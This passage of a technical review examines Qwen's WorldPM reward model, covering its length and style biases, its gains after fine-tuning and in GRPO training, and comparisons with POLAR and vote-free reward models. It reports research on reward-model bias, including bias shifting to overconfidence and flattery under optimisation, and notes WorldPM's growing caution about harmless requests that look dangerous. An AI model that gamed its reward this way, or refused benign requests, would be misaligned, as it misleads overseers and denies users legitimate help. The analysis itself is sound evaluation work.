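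WorldPM made far more mistakes on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred than on pairs where the longer one was. But it never judged by length alone, which would have given 0% accuracy on the first group and 100% on the second. Wang and colleagues infer that the model first learns the pattern that fits most of the data, and that the exceptions then force it to learn features that explain both groups.

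The stable 82% is the best support for this reading. If training had only reduced the weight on length, the model would have become more accurate on the exceptions and less accurate on the rest. It improved on the exceptions and lost little accuracy elsewhere, so it must have learned something about the answers besides their length.

The same pattern explains the falling phi. Suppose the longer answer wins 60 of 100 votes and is equally likely to come first or second. A model with an accuracy of 82% on those 60 and 57% on the other 40 would pick the longer answer about 66 times, for a phi of 0.33. If its accuracy on the other 40 rose to 67%, it would pick the longer answer about 62 times, and phi would fall to 0.25.

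### Picking the best of 256 answers

A reward model's biases matter most when it chooses a chatbot's answers. Wang and colleagues tested WorldPM in this role with best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot, wrote 256 answers to each prompt in Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. Versions of the 7B and 72B WorldPM models saved at different points in training each picked the answer they scored highest, and each benchmark's AI judge graded the picks.

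With more training, WorldPM picked shorter answers on both benchmarks, and the 72B model picked shorter answers than the 7B model did. The two judges reacted differently.

| | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount of training for the 72B model | About 10 million pairs | 0.6 million pairs |
| 72B against 7B, without style control | 72B clearly better | Hard to separate |
| 72B against 7B, with the benchmark's own style control | 72B clearly better | 72B better |

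Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the judges' instructions. Arena Hard has its judge write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the two candidates, and then consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. AlpacaEval has its judge choose the best output "from a human perspective", with no mention of brevity. The researchers add that AlpacaEval's judge does not reason before its verdict, although the instructions printed in the paper call for a short explanation first.

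AlpacaEval is known to be sensitive to length. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Their length correction narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

The explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks also use different prompts. Giving both judges the same instructions would show how much of the difference comes from their wording. Whatever the cause, a developer who used uncorrected AlpacaEval scores to decide when to stop training the 72B model would have stopped after 4% of the data, long before its Arena Hard results peaked.

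### Is WorldPM neutral about style?

Qwen says on the model card that WorldPM becomes "more style-neutral" as it scales and overcomes style biases. The phi analysis cannot establish neutrality because it uses StackExchange data. A model that predicted every vote correctly would have the same phi as the voters, which is above zero. Training therefore pushes WorldPM towards that community's style preferences. For example, Stack Overflow's *How do I write a good answer?* advises contributors that "Brevity is acceptable, but fuller explanations are better."

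The best-of-256 results come from outside StackExchange, but they are consistent with both explanations. WorldPM's scores may no longer depend on length, or the model may have learned the preferences of forum voters, who may prefer shorter answers than chatbots usually write.

A direct test would vary length while holding correctness fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this for five other reward models in *One Bias After Another*, using school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer and two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a wordy version averaging 477. A model without length bias should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. An older model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when it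 was wordy. They sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one, so a declining preference for length can turn into a bias against it.

Length and formatting are only part of style, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for emotional or cultural preferences. In *Sentiment Control*, Arena's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The analysis is observational, so some of that advantage may reflect better answers, but preferences about tone could be one of the remaining differences between WorldPM and Arena voters.

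Reducing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a reward model and a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. WorldPM's reliance on length fell through ordinary training, so the same problems may not arise there.

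Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another trait. They recommend examining the answers a chatbot gives when its output is optimized for the reward model's score, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length. The best-of-256 experiment produced answers that could be checked this way, but Wang and colleagues report only the answers' length and benchmark scores.

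## What WorldPM adds to fine-tuned reward models and RLHF

Developers usually fine-tune a reward model on purpose-made preference pairs before using it, so the practical value of training on forum data depends on how much of the benefit remains after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7B and 72B models with and without prior WorldPM training, then repeated the comparison in Qwen's own RLHF process.

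### Fine-tuning on purpose-made pairs

The team used three datasets. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 pairs with annotators' helpfulness ratings, UltraFeedback has about 100,000 with ratings from GPT-4, and the RLHFlow project's dataset has about 800,000. On each dataset, the team trained one model starting from plain Qwen2.5 and another starting from its WorldPM version. Every run went through the data at least twice, and the team kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

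The table shows how many percentage points WorldPM added to average accuracy, after style control for length and formatting.

| Tests | 7B, HelpSteer2 | 7B, UltraFeedback | 7B, RLHFlow | 72B, HelpSteer2 | 72B, UltraFeedback | 72B, RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8) | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial (3) | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective (3) | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
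| Safety (4) | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The paper reports relative gains, which look larger than gains in percentage points. For example, WorldPM raised the 72B model's accuracy on RM-Bench's coding questions after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 from 60.75% to 69.30%, a gain of 8.55 points that the paper reports as 14.08%.

WorldPM helps a lot when there is little purpose-made data, but the benefit generally shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows, most clearly for the 72B model on objective tests. The 72B model with WorldPM, fine-tuned on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, beat the 72B model without WorldPM, fine-tuned on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, on all eight objective tests. But it lost on seven of the eight to the model fine-tuned on 800,000 RLHFlow pairs without WorldPM. The datasets differ in quality and subject, so these comparisons don't show how many votes can replace one purpose-made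 label.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's ability to spot planted flaws, which was the ability that improved most reliably with more votes. WorldPM reached about 90% on RM-Bench's chat questions, which test for planted factual errors, but the fine-tuned 72B models scored between 79% and 85%. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple features and pulls the model towards the result that the fine-tuning data alone would give.

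WorldPM had mixed effects on RewardBench's safety questions. It raised the score of the 7B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 by 3.9 points but lowered the score of the one fine-tuned on UltraFeedback by 2.3. For the 72B model, some scores rose and others fell, all by less than two points. The researchers think the cause may be WorldPM's growing caution about harmless requests that look dangerous.

### How much of the gain comes from style

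WorldPM helps partly by making fine-tuned reward models rely less on length and formatting, which shows most clearly on the adversarial test OffsetBias. When the 7B model was fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, using WorldPM raised its accuracy from 63.8% to 82.4% without style control and from 78.9% to 86.6% with style control. Style control added 15.1 points for the model without WorldPM and 4.2 points for the model with WorldPM, which suggests that style had caused more of the first model's errors.

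The larger figure is arguably more useful to a developer, because a reward model in RLHF normally has no style correction. On objective tests, style explains little of the 72B model's benefit. Its average gain after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 was 5.1 points without style control and 5.2 with it.

### More votes before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the 72B model that had trained on 5 million and 10 million pairs, to see whether the full 15 million were necessary. They fine-tuned each version on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, then tested the resulting reward models on PPE and by having each one pick the best of 64 chatbot answers.

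Much of the benefit had already appeared at 5 million pairs, and the researchers see such large early gains as typical of scaling laws. With more pairs, accuracy on PPE's checked answers rose most consistently, while the subjective measures fluctuated considerably. The researchers' conclusion that more WorldPM training consistently gives better fine-tuned models is therefore too strong for the subjective measures.

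### Results in RLHF

For the RLHF test, the team trained two 72B reward models on Qwen's private preference data, only one of which had first gone through WorldPM training. The team then used each one to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

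| Test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house: coding | 56.63 | 64.51 | 7.88 |
| In-house: instruction following | 61.19 | 66.22 | 5.03 |
| In-house: creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 | 4.55 |
| In-house: mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 | 2.31 |
| In-house: open questions | 70.32 | 71.42 | 1.10 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 | 2.07 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.90 | 91.04 | 0.14 |
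| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 | 0.06 |

The paper's abstract reports in-house gains of "4% to 8%", but the gains on only three of the five measures fall in that range. These gains are differences in points, while those in the fine-tuning results are relative percentages. Scores on the public benchmarks changed less, partly because scores above 90 leave little room for improvement.

Scores rose in all eight comparisons, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Wang and colleagues report one result for each reward model and no margin of error. The in-house tests follow Arena Hard's method, so even the mathematics and coding scores depend on an AI judge's opinion. The gain in creative writing is notable because training on more votes had not improved WorldPM's own results on taste. Forum training may help a reward model learn taste from later data, or the judge may give higher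 scores to the shorter answers that WorldPM tends to favour.

### Where reward models are still needed

WorldPM's strengths do not match developers' needs very well. More votes and larger models help most on tasks whose answers can be checked, where developers often have other sources of reward. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Retrieval systems can look up facts, and language models can compare an answer with a reference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods now cover most of the objective qualities developers care about. They consider reward models indispensable for matters of taste, but more votes brought no steady improvement there.

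In practice, the division is less clear. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, rule-based training typically needs a known answer or a set of tests for every task, while a learned reward model can apply its criteria to new tasks. Rules can also work badly on tasks with known answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trained language models on questions from many subjects. With rule-based rewards, average accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9% between 20,000 and 100,000 examples. With a trained reward model that gave right-or-wrong verdicts, it rose from 30.8% to 32.4% between 20,000 and 40,000 examples. These results support learned judges of correctness, but they provide little evidence about learning from votes.

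WorldPM may be most useful for detecting the kinds of flaws in its adversarial tests, such as a well-written answer that misses the point of the question. No simple rule can detect that flaw, but WorldPM got steadily better at detecting it as it trained on more votes. This ability is hard to keep through fine-tuning, since the 72B model's advantage on these tests disappeared when it was fine-tuned on the two larger datasets.

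For matters of taste, Wang and colleagues recommend better annotation and new ways of modelling preferences that go beyond surface features. They also argue against relying on the conscious judgements of a few people, because "we don't truly understand human preferences ourselves". Labellers who follow written guidelines can apply only the criteria in them, whereas a vote may reflect reasons that the voter could not state. The researchers therefore want models to learn from choices that people make naturally.

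These two recommendations are in tension, since better annotation usually means more deliberate judgement. The tests of taste also don't directly support the case for votes. Wang and colleagues can reply that those tests use deliberate labels, or votes from a different community. But if no available test measures the preferences they have in mind, their claim is hard to check.

Several later projects have tried to make better use of deliberate judgements. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains reward models to write critiques that resemble human ones, so that each verdict comes with a reason, but reports that good human critiques are difficult and expensive to collect. *C2* (2026) uses rubrics, or explicit lists of criteria, for tasks where correctness is hard to verify. With one 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58.3% on four benchmarks, 3.3 points above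 a reward model that reasoned without rubrics. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), reward models that output a single score lead the RewardBench and RM-Bench rankings, but their scores are opaque and prone to bias from surface features. Models that explain their verdicts are easier to inspect, but their results vary more from run to run.

### POLAR: learning to tell models apart

In July 2025, two months after WorldPM, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* introduced POLAR, a method that needs no human preferences in its main training stage. Its researchers collected answers from many language models. For each prompt, the reward model takes one answer as a reference and scores two others, one from the same language model as the reference and one from a different model. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss raises the score of the answer from the same model.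 The reward model therefore learns how similar two answers are in origin, not which is better.

For fine-tuning, human annotators rank three answers to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. In RLHF, every prompt comes with a reference answer, and the chatbot gets a higher reward for answers that are more consistent with it.

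The POLAR team compared its models with five conventional reward models, including the 72B WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. They used each reward model to train four chatbots and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. Among the conventional models other than WorldPM, Skywork-Reward-27B produced the highest average for each chatbot.

| Reward model | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
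|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 56.49 | 47.36 | 54.95 | 64.49 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 58.34 | 49.44 | 57.84 | 66.64 |
| WorldPM-72B, UltraFeedback | 60.49 | 49.64 | 58.83 | 67.15 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 62.60 | 52.71 | 60.35 | 68.55 |
| POLAR-7B | 63.18 | 56.33 | 60.90 | 70.47 |

This is good evidence for WorldPM from outside Qwen, though the group isn't entirely separate, since Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang of Fudan University are authors of both papers. For each of the four chatbots, WorldPM beat every other conventional reward model on average, though by only 0.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B. WorldPM is much larger than the others, so its size may account for some of its lead.

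POLAR's lead over WorldPM is harder to interpret because only POLAR uses a reference answer. An experiment with InternLM3-8B helps separate the causes. The chatbot scored 63.18 when trained with the full 7B POLAR model, 60.76 when POLAR skipped the stage of learning to tell models apart, and 59.73 when POLAR also had no references. That stage therefore mattered more than the references. But the version with neither still came within a point of WorldPM and beat Skywork-Reward-27B, which suggests that POLAR's fine-tuning data was also unusually good. Training the chatbot to imitate the reference answers directly gave only 56.44, so the references were not enough on their own.

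POLAR also has the fitted scaling formula that WorldPM lacks. Across five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on held-out data followed

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about 9%. The formula fits closely, with an R² of 0.989, but it does not forecast how well a reward model will predict human preferences or improve a chatbot. The 1.8B and 7B versions did about equally well at predicting preferences, yet the 7B version gave better RLHF results for all four chatbots.

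### Do better benchmark scores mean better chatbots?

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied this question with RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several equally good answers. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25% instead of 50%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

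Some of that drop comes from the format, since a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would beat all three wrong answers only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The new test still leaves more room for improvement than the original, on which WorldPM's fine-tuned models often scored above 95% in chat and reasoning.

Across 113 reward models, scores on the new benchmark predicted best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87, but predicted RLHF results poorly. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with 17 reward models and found that those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 could produce similarly good chatbots. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the chatbot came from different lineages. WorldPM did not show that pattern in the POLAR comparison, where it improved InternLM3-8B by 4.0 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 3.9. Still, the few points that WorldPM adds to a fine-tuned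 model's benchmark accuracy may not produce a better chatbot, so the GRPO test is more informative than the larger set of benchmark results.

### Reward models without votes

Web text can supply some of the training signal without human votes. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* cuts passages of mathematical text in two and treats the true ending as the chosen answer and the endings of other passages as rejected ones. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, and by up to 16.1 points on mathematics. When cuts had to fall between sentences, the gain was only 0.8 points. The researchers think allowing cuts within sentences worked better because more of the wrong endings then came from the same document, which made them harder to reject.

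The best of these models, with 7 billion parameters, scored 57.0 on RewardBench 2, far below the leading score of 84.1 from a Skywork model trained on curated pairs. In RLHF, training the reward model on web text added only about two points to a 3-billion-parameter chatbot's accuracy on a mathematics test. GRPO raised accuracy from 26.8% to 42.0% with this reward model, and to 39.9% with a version that had not trained on the web text. No one has compared web text with forum votes using the same model and amount of data, which would show how much the votes themselves contribute.

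An overlapping team extended the idea to images in October 2026 in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan et al., 2026). They trained a small scoring layer to prefer real captions to altered copies, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. Two versions trained on different kinds of alteration scored about the same on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at detecting invented details. The team then retrained the layer on a captioning model's own outputs, using automatic checks to identify the mistakes. The captions it selected then contained fewer invented details, even though its scores fell on every reward benchmark. The result suggests that more forum votes might not teach WorldPM to catch chatbots' mistakes, because these may differ from the mistakes people make in forum answers.
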